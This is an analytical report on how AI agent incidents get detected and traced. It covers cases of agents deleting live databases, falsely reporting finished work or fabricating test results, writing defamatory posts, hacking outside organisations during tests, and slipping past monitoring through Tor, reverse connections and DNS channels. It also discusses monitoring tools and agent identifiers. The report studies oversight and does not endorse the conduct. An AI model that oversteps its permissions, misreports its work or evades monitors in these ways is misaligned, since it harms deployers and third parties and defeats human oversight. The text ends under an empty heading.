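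This knowledge helps only if the deployer sees the damage and compares it with the request. Damage to the deployer's own systems is often obvious. When an agent harms a stranger, the deployer's only evidence may be a few extra connections in a network log.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had told it to change nothing, and SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune (2025) reports how long the deletion went unnoticed.

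The agent's own account was partly true. When Lemkin questioned it, it admitted running unauthorised commands, and Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. But it also told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

Alexey Grigorev lost the live systems behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on 26 February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains that he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers according to a stored list of what already exists. He had left the list on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to build new ones. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, knew that this made no sense and stopped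 the agent. Someone who didn't know his setup might have seen nothing wrong in the same output.

He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, which included the live site, and proposed deleting everything through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and agreed. Soon afterwards he checked the course site and found it down. His timeline puts both the deletion and his search for backups at about 11 p.m., so he noticed within minutes. When he asked where the database was, the agent correctly answered that it was gone. Its earlier report that it was removing duplicates had misled him. The backups had disappeared too, but Amazon's support staff found a copy and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

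The third case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had been working on a test copy of the system when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Within ten minutes, Crane was complaining publicly to Railway's chief executive.

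When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Railway confirms that an agent used a stored token to delete the volume, so the agent correctly described what it did. Its explanation of why it did so is weaker evidence, because the model wrote it afterwards. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway both later said the missing data was back.

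Grigorev and Crane noticed so quickly because people were relying on the systems that broke. Other deployers have had equally obvious losses. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It instead deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

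Sometimes the agent reports the damage itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a Claude Opus 5 agent that reported in July 2026 that it had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups recovered only part of the data.

These deployers were almost certainly the first to notice, but even ten minutes was too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. These cases are also among the easiest to detect, because a missing database stops a business from working.

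### False reports of finished work

An agent that falsely reports success gives its deployer less reason to check its work. Many examples come from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. The paper collects apparent cases of scheming from screenshots and conversations that people posted on the social network X.

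In one case, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files to disk. The user asked it twice to check, and it said both times that the files were saved, but they existed only in the model's working text and were later lost. In another case, an agent running on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. The chatbot Grok told a user for months that proposed edits to its online encyclopedia were going through a review process that did not exist.

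The first user could have caught the falsehood in seconds by opening the folder. Asking the agent to check its own work could not replace that check, because both answers came from the same source.

In the known cases, agents less often concealed their behaviour well enough to survive a careful check. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 25 involved some deception as well as overreach, but only five involved steps by the agent that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. Later in 2026, however, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened the company's monitoring.

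### The 698 cases that users posted online

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or deployers do not share. Their count also includes "scheming-related" incidents, in which an agent might openly ignore an instruction.

The study covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers gathered 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or an alarmed reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event and excluding experiments left 698 incidents.

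Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints about AI can't explain most of the growth.

Publicity could still explain part of the rise. After a few screenshots go viral, more users know what to look for and what evidence to post, so the share of convincing reports may rise even if agents behave no worse. Several popular agents, including the open-source OpenClaw, also came out during the period, and more use would produce more incidents. The study has no figure for total use, so it cannot show whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

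The individual cases vary in quality:

- Users chose what to post, so dramatic stories from technically minded people are probably overrepresented. Employees bound by confidentiality may post nothing.
- Anyone can fake a screenshot. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but they could not authenticate most of the images.
- An agent that deletes the wrong file may simply have misunderstood the request. The scoring model had instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but the researchers admit that the boundary is blurred.

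Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

Convincing posts are also so rare that even a small error rate could make many of the high scores false positives. Only about 0.5% of the posts that passed the first filter scored 5 or more. If the scoring model wrongly gave such a score to just one in 500 unconvincing posts, about 365 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be false positives. In a test on 52 hand-picked posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other, but that sample is too small to rule out such a low error rate.

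The study is good evidence that users notice many forms of misbehaviour, including some missing from conventional records. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, contained only a small fraction of these incidents. But somebody had to notice an incident before it could appear on X, so the study doesn't measure how many users failed to notice misbehaviour.

### When the harm lands on a stranger

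The study's highest-scoring incident had a victim outside the deployer's own systems. In early 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. That claim is self-serving, but the operator also shared the agent's standing instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in them explicitly designed to cause such behaviour.

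The operator had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This was a sensible way to protect the operator's own files, but it meant that nothing belonging to the operator broke when the agent attacked someone else. The operator also switched between models from different providers, so no single developer would have had the full record.

Network traffic can sometimes reveal that an agent is acting outside its task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team training an agent model called ROME learned of its misbehaviour from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the team compared the alert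 times with the agents' logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code.

Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. In the most striking case, an agent had opened a connection from inside the network to an outside machine, which could then send commands back through that connection. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not stop this. Because the team was both developer and deployer, it had the logs it needed to identify the cause. With only the firewall's information, it might have spent much longer looking for a human intruder.

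Mining traffic stands out because training servers have no reason to mine cryptocurrency. A travel agency's price-comparing agent is harder to judge because it visits hotel websites all day. If it guesses a password on one of them, the network log may show only another encrypted connection to a familiar address. The agent's tool log would show the guess, but someone would have to read it. Even unusual traffic can go unnoticed, as it did at the contractor that ran Anthropic's hacking tests.

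### Practical tools for deployers

| Tool | How it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of agents, with an owner, a task and permissions for each | Staff can check whether an act was authorised and know whom to ask | Agents that employees start without telling anyone |
| Separate credentials for each agent | The logs show which agent acted, and an attempt to exceed its permissions fails | An agent that finds someone else's credentials |
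| Logs the agent cannot edit | Staff can compare the agent's report with what it did | Anything nobody reads or searches for |
| Approval for risky actions | A person can stop the action before it happens | Actions that people approve without reading |
| Alerts on unusual outbound traffic | Staff may learn of harm to strangers | Attacks on sites the agent normally visits |

An inventory will usually be incomplete, but a company can look for the agents it left out by checking its network traffic. If a machine with no listed agent contacts a model provider's servers all night, the company should find out why.

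PocketOS shows why separate credentials need narrow permissions. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases. If the token had worked only for web addresses, the deletion would have failed with an error message. The agent also found the token in a file unrelated to its task, so giving an agent its own credentials is not enough if it can read everyone else's.

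A log is safe from the agent only if a separate program records each action as it happens and stores the record where the agent's account can't change or delete it. In one of the cases from X, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site and then claimed that the user had sent the message. A log that recorded the sender of every message would have shown immediately that Claude had sent it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that deployers also keep records of how the agent was set up and which tools it had, and give them to investigators on request.

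It is unclear how many deployers have these tools. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed companies' monitoring policies and identified the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap. The three deletion cases suggest that even people who work in software may have weak controls. SaaStr did not realise that its test and live versions shared a database. Grigorev had put two projects in one set-up, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. These cases can't show how common such weaknesses are, because deployers whose controls stop an agent rarely make the news.

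### When people approve without reading

Approval is the only tool in the table that gives the deployer a chance to stop an action before it happens, and it depends on the user's attention. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read, its user needs 100 minutes a day to read them all. Someone who has approved 199 harmless requests has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed warned that people check agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

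Reading a request may not be enough either. Grigorev knew that the agent was about to delete things through Terraform, and its explanation made sense to him. But he had not seen it replace a file, and that replacement made the deletion dangerous. He now lets the agent only draft plans, which he reviews before running every command himself. That is safer, but he gives up much of the convenience of having an agent.

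A deployer can avoid some of this work by checking outcomes instead of reading transcripts. For example, it can check whether a website loads, a file exists or a database has roughly as many rows as yesterday. Grigorev has set up a program that restores a fresh copy of his database from the backup every night and counts the rows in one table. This takes less than an hour and would reveal an empty backup whatever the agent had said about it.

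Deployers need checks that the agent can't control, because an agent can fabricate the results of tests it runs and reports itself. Replit's agent reportedly fabricated test results (AI Incident Database, *SaaStr* page), and another agent in the X study invented data to make a failed repair look successful.

Outcome checks find damage only after it has happened, so they work best when the deployer can still undo it. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has kept deleted data for 48 hours, even when the deletion request comes through the interface the agent used. A customer who checks the database once a day would now have time to recover the data.

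Checks on the outcome are much less useful for protecting third parties. If someone asks an agent for a dishwasher manual and gets the right one, the outcome looks perfect, even if the agent broke into a server to fetch it. To catch that, the deployer would have to compare the systems the agent logged in to with those it had permission to use. A program could do this from the tool log without anyone reading the transcript, but only if the deployer had written down the permissions beforehand.

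## Who noticed first in the known incidents

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, whereas Anthropic found break-ins by its own agents that the targets had missed. More incidents became public between August and October 2026, some noticed first by the target and others by the developer. Nobody has said who first noticed Meta's and Google's incidents.

### The UK institute's test

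The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the comparison took 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

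In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found a software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's diagram of what followed. The agent emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. A suspicious outsider tested the code in an isolated environment, and a GitHub user, possibly the same person, warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to post a fake independent review. A maintainer refused the change.

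AISI's own security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the activity began. It flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour.

The GitHub user probably noticed before AISI did. The agent was still running when the user posted the warning, because it argued back, and AISI stopped everything within an hour of its own alert. AISI does not give the order of events in its summary. The user had found only malware and could not have known that a government test was behind it. AISI was the first to recognise that an agent was acting outside its task, partly by luck, because the alarm depended on the agent's choice of Tor. The institute accepts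 that monitoring built for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. It has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Meta blamed Irregular, the contractor that had also run Anthropic's exercises. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. Neither report settles whether Meta, Irregular or the hacked company noticed first.

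Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Willison writes that Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google had decided that it didn't need to disclose them because the model had not harmed the companies.

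Google was the fourth developer whose agents had attacked real organisations in Irregular's tests. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement in July. If Google did the same, both companies found their incidents more because of that announcement than because each noticed a problem independently.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's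 personal information.

The sources give different dates for the break-in. Information Age puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake.

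OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email a day later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's security agencies did not detect the intrusion, and the government has ordered an inquiry into why.

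OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the break-in. It may have taken up to 54 days to find the incident, and it then took at least 29 more to tell the agency. Instant detection would therefore have shortened the delay by at most about two thirds.

### OpenAI's published list

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training or tests, including some in which models tried to hide mistakes or made up data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later the list had grown to 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months afterwards. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three only in August or September.

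In one of the four incidents, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems. OpenAI rated both incidents as critical. In a third, on 26 June, an agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later.

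The hospital agent had repeatedly questioned in its chain of thought whether its actions were ethical, and the agent with the wallet had questioned whether it had permission. A monitor that read their reasoning could have flagged these doubts. OpenAI had a second model grade the hospital agent's work, but it marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, says that when a scoring program overlooks cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again. Training could therefore favour misbehaviour that the grader can't detect.

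The most recent case on the list dates from 6 October, when an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI published it within ten days, but that doesn't show that its new monitoring works faster, because a list published in mid-October can include only the October incidents that were found almost immediately.

### Traces left in public

Some agents left messages where anyone could read them. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki where the Nightingale collective later found them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had already known for weeks. OpenAI said it had kept the case to itself because it resembled others it had disclosed. Six independent investigators then found ten more websites the agents had used this way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI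 and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The agents had mostly used these sites as message boards and had not hacked them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records after the news about other wikis. Willison reports that it found edits to test pages, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, and the foundation announced its findings in early October. It could have seen the activity for almost five months, but such edits look much like other test edits to a wiki anyone can edit.

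The attack on RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software, was far more obvious. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* describes how hundreds of malicious packages arrived on a Monday and a Tuesday, and the registry stopped accepting new users. This was probably the May attack that three independent researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, attributed to OpenAI's agents in September. If so, RubyGems detected the attack within a day or two, but nobody publicly identified the attacker for about four months.

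### The cases side by side

The table covers agents that entered or harmed outside systems. "Not disclosed" means the companies' statements and the press accounts named above don't provide that information.

| Case (2026) | First to detect it | How | After how long | Who identified the agent | When the target was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Target | Connected security events | Within 2.5 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | 20 July |
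| Anthropic: malicious package on PyPI | PyPI | Automatic defences | About an hour | Anthropic | 27 July or later |
| Anthropic: two other incidents found in July | Developer | Search of old transcripts | Up to 114 days | Anthropic | 27 July or later |
| Anthropic: January incident | Developer | Transcripts left out of the first search | 6 to 8 months | Anthropic | By 9 September |
| AISI's test, July | Probably a GitHub user, then the deployer | Suspicion about the code; alert on Tor traffic | Up to 3 days | AISI | GitHub before AISI's report in August; others not disclosed |
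| Meta's model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Meta confirmed it | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini, May | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google knew in July | Google confirmed it | Not disclosed |
| Medicare portal, June | Developer | Search of old runs | Up to 54 days | OpenAI | 10 September |
| OpenAI's four June cases | Developer, as far as is known | Not disclosed | Until August or September in three cases | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
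| DseWiki, from May | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Outside researchers, in public; OpenAI knew earlier | Not disclosed |
| Wikimedia, from May | Target | Search of its own records | Up to 5 months | Wikimedia | Found out for itself |
| RubyGems, May | Target, probably | Flood of malicious packages | Within 2 days | Outside researchers | Not disclosed |

### How the kind of harm changes the answer

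In noisy attacks, the target or a registry usually noticed first, within hours or days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions, and those that attacked RubyGems published hundreds of packages. PyPI caught a single package, but it routinely scans packages for malware. None of these defenders could work out on their own which company's agents were responsible.

Quiet intrusions took much longer to discover, and it was usually the developer who found them. Anthropic and OpenAI found them by searching old records one to eight months after the event. The targets had perhaps a few odd requests in their logs and no reason to look at them.

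When an agent damages its deployer's own systems, the deployer tends to notice within minutes, as happened when agents deleted deployers' databases. The developer is unlikely to notice first, because the deployer is already complaining by the time a reviewer could read the transcript.

When agents' deception stays inside the developer, there may be no outside victim to raise the alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice their agents' message board, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents learned of it even later. If staff miss such behaviour or fail to report it, nobody else is likely to find it until the agents act outside the company.

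The split between noisy and quiet intrusions isn't firm, since people call an intrusion quiet partly because nobody noticed it. The agent in the Medicare portal ran commands on the server and left a test file there, and Hugging Face's alarms might well have picked up an agent that did the same on its server. The defenders who noticed quickly also tend to be the ones who check for malicious code every day. A dozen rows are too few to separate the effect of a noisy agent from the effect of an alert target.

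### Why the table cannot give a rate

Developers and targets noticed first in about the same number of rows, but the rows are not a fair sample. Nearly all of them come from training or tests at four AI companies and one government institute, often with safety filters off. Outside AISI's test, the developer was also the deployer, so the table can't show which of the two would notice first when a paying customer runs the agent.

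Disclosure is selective too. Google kept its break-ins private for about two months, and OpenAI held back the wiki case. In October Anthropic described its agents' activity on several websites without naming the sites. Willison notes that two sources told The New York Times the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Targets may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

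Suppose developers notice first in 100 incidents and targets notice first in another 100. If developers publish 50 of theirs and targets publish 10, developers will appear to have noticed first in 83% of the public cases (50 out of 60), when the true figure is 50%.

The incidents in METR's catalogue depend heavily on what developers publish. Of the 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents that accompany new models, and only three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference largely reflects how much detail Anthropic publishes, and is very weak evidence about whose agents misbehave more. A developer that published nothing and never let METR test its models would not appear in such a list.

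### A simple model of who is first

A small calculation can show how the parties' speeds combine. The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from the incidents.

Suppose each party notices at a constant rate, so that if it has missed the agent so far, its chance of noticing tomorrow is the same as it was on the first day. A party that takes 10 days on average has a rate of 1/10 per day. Suppose also that the parties notice independently of one another. With rates r₁, r₂ and r₃:

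- the chance that party i is first is rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)
- the average wait until anyone notices is 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

If the target takes 10 days on average to notice, the developer 20 and the deployer 40, their rates of noticing are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 per day. These add up to 0.175, so somebody notices after 5.7 days on average. The target notices first in 57% of cases, because 0.1 is 57% of 0.175.

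| Average time to notice (target / developer / deployer) | Target first | Developer first | Deployer first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 40 days | 57% | 29% | 14% | 5.7 days |
| 10 / **10** / 40 days | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4.4 days |
| **5** / 20 / 40 days | 73% | 18% | 9% | 3.6 days |
| 10 / 20 / **20** days | 50% | 25% | 25% | 5.0 days |

Three parties watching together notice much sooner than the fastest of them would alone, because each sometimes notices early when the others don't. Halving the developer's time to notice cuts the wait by 1.3 days, even though the developer is still first in fewer than half the cases. Halving the target's time helps more, because the target was already the fastest. This comparison leaves out what each improvement would cost. One developer can speed up the monitoring of all its customers' agents, whereas better alarms at one target protect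 only that target.

The assumption of a constant rate does not fit the real cases well. When one company is both developer and deployer, only two parties are left who could notice, with a combined rate of 0.15 per day in this example. The chance that neither would notice for 85 days is about 1 in 345,000 (e^(−0.15 × 85)), yet the earliest of the incidents Anthropic found in July went unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic had almost no chance of noticing while it believed the tests were offline, and then found three incidents within about a day of starting to look.

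It is also doubtful that the parties' detection times are independent, because whatever hides an agent from one party may hide it from the others. An agent that copies one file and leaves produces few log entries for the target and only a few suspicious lines in a long transcript. In the extreme case, any incident that took the target twice as long as usual to notice would also take the developer and the deployer twice as long as usual. The target would then always notice first, and the average time until someone noticed would be 10 days instead of 5.7. Halving the developer's time would not shorten this, because it would only match the target's. Extra monitoring therefore helps most when it catches what the other parties miss.

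Some incidents may also be invisible to everyone. Under the original assumptions, only about 0.5% of incidents would still be unnoticed after 30 days. If a fifth of incidents leave nothing that any party would recognise, that figure rises to about 20% and stays close to it no matter how much time passes. The average wait for discovered cases would be 5.7 days either way, so an analyst who had only those cases could not tell that a fifth of incidents were missing.

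### Estimating the cases nobody has found

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second batch probably contains about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, would in principle work for incidents that two parties discover separately.

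Suppose targets find 20 incidents, developers find 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers have found half of the targets' incidents. If they have also found about half of the incidents the targets missed, their 30 are about half of the total, so the total is about 60 (20 × 30 / 10). The two lists contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

Targets and developers both found far too few of the same real incidents to support this kind of estimate. If targets had found 6 incidents and developers 10, one shared case would imply a total of 60, two would imply 30 and three would imply 20, so a single disputed case could double or halve the estimate. Developers also often withhold the names of targets, which can make it impossible to tell whether two reports describe the same incident. For example, it would be hard to match a hospital's report of a strange intrusion with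 an unnamed organisation in OpenAI's list.

The discoveries also weren't independent. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case that both a target and a developer investigated, but OpenAI had read Hugging Face's disclosure before it made the connection. Wikimedia searched its records because researchers had found agents on other wikis. When one discovery prompts another, the overlap grows and the method underestimates the number of hidden incidents. The method can also overestimate that number, because a developer that hears about an incident from the target can no longer find it unaided. This shrinks the overlap, and dividing by a smaller overlap gives a larger total.

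The formula can give a misleading estimate, as it does for Anthropic's own searches. The first search found three incidents, and the wider second search found the same three and one more. The formula therefore gives a total of four (3 × 4 / 3), which would mean that no incidents remain undiscovered. But the searches were not independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the second. Any intrusion that Anthropic could not recognise in either search would also be missing from the estimate.

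A more useful estimate would need two lists of incidents compiled independently. For instance, an outside body could collect intrusion reports from targets over six months while a developer, without seeing those reports, searched its transcripts from the same period. The estimate would still cover only the kinds of incident that both sides had some chance of noticing.

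## Tracing an agent to its source and reaching someone who can stop it

RubyGems stopped accepting new users within two days of the attack in May 2026, but nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI's agents for about four months. RubyGems had seen the attack but not whose agents were behind it, and a developer with the transcripts may receive no complaint that would prompt it to check them. The source would be easier to find if agents carried an identifier that the target could read, or if the target sent its evidence to developers and asked them to search their transcripts. Someone would still have to reach a person who can stop the agent.

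### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a basic identifier that shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller design. Each identifier refers to one instance of a system, roughly one user's chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently.

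The company that hosts the agent would issue the identifier and send it with each request to an outside service. The identifier would link to a description of the system, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that started this one or that it started. Those links between agents would have been useful at Hugging Face, where the attack came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, because a common parent would have shown that the sandboxes belonged together.

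In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent goes wrong and spams discussion forums. Each forum blocks it and reports its identifier to the host company. The company sees several complaints about the same agent, investigates, and can shut it down. Without the identifier, each forum could still block an account or address, but the agent could move on to the next forum, and nobody would know that the complaints were about the same agent.

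An attacker might copy a genuine identifier and attach it to a different agent. A digital signature can tie the identifier to a particular output. Chan and colleagues warn that if people trusted a system without this protection, innocent users could be falsely accused.

An agent's identifier need not name its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations. But even a nameless identifier can threaten privacy. If a personal assistant shows the same one to every website for a year, the websites can combine their records into a detailed picture of its user.

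### Signed requests on the web

A simpler system is already in use for web traffic. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The operator of an automated program creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
3. The program signs its requests with the private key and includes that web address.
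4. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

No central authority issues the keys, and any website can check them. But a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who controls the address, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The security vendor CHEQ reports that OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent and that Google started signing requests from its bots in June 2026. If a travel agency's ChatGPT agent misbehaved on a hotel's website, the hotel could tell from the signature that it should contact OpenAI, but not which agency or run was responsible. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes the underlying difficulty: a hosted agent works for whichever user gave it the task, whereas a search engine's crawler works for one company.

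The system is still changing. A working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, adopted the draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) on 1 September, according to its document history. The draft has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its list, but websites may keep accepting it until their saved copies of the list expire. An agent that stole a signing key could therefore leave a false trail for a while.

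Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let websites admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a specific sender. This would protect the privacy of a user whose agent is researching an illness, but give a hotel much less help in tracing an intruder.

### When the agent has no reason to sign

The main objection to identifiers is that an agent using a stolen password will not identify itself. Meunier and Major accept this limit. Their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and signing is optional. Most web requests are unsigned, so a website can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. In the incidents of 2026, agents used throwaway accounts, other people's credentials and Tor, so the requests that needed tracing would probably not have carried a voluntary identifier.

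The usual reply is that the agent doesn't have to cooperate, because whoever runs it also controls the network it starts from and can label all the traffic that leaves. Chan and colleagues discuss one option, reserving a block of internet addresses for agents. A gateway could also sign the agent's web requests with a key that the agent cannot read. If the network behind Mythos 5's test had used a published block, and the agent had connected to PyPI directly, PyPI could have looked up the address and known whom to call.

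This reply works well for direct connections but less well when the agent goes through someone else's machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a hijacked program on the cloud service Modal, so their traffic would have carried Modal's address even if OpenAI had labeled the first connection. The operator could block such detours by allowing connections only to approved addresses, but a network that strict might have prevented the attack.

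Labels can also miss traffic that takes an unexpected route. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a demonstration in which the security firm Check Point got data out of ChatGPT's code sandbox. The sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but allowed DNS queries, which computers use to look up website addresses. Check Point hid messages in those queries and could also send commands back. A signature on web requests would not have covered this channel. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

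In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their test networks were sealed. An engineer who thinks a network has no outgoing traffic is unlikely to label it. The labels would therefore have to cover every network that agents use, including the supposedly offline ones.

Operators also need a reason to accept labels, because websites can use labels to block agents. Chan and colleagues suggest offering labelled agents faster or less restricted access. CHEQ reports that Shopify, which hosts online shops, already lets bots with verified signatures make more requests.

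| Method | Who issues it | What it reveals | Who can check it | Steps it speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each agent | Company hosting the agent | The system and session; the user only to authorised parties | Services that receive it | Recognition, attribution and notification |
| Signed web request | Operator of the program | The web address that publishes the key | Any website | Attribution to an operator; sometimes recognition |
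| Reserved address block | Operator of the network | The network the traffic came from | Anyone with the published list | Recognition and notification |

### Asking developers to search their transcripts

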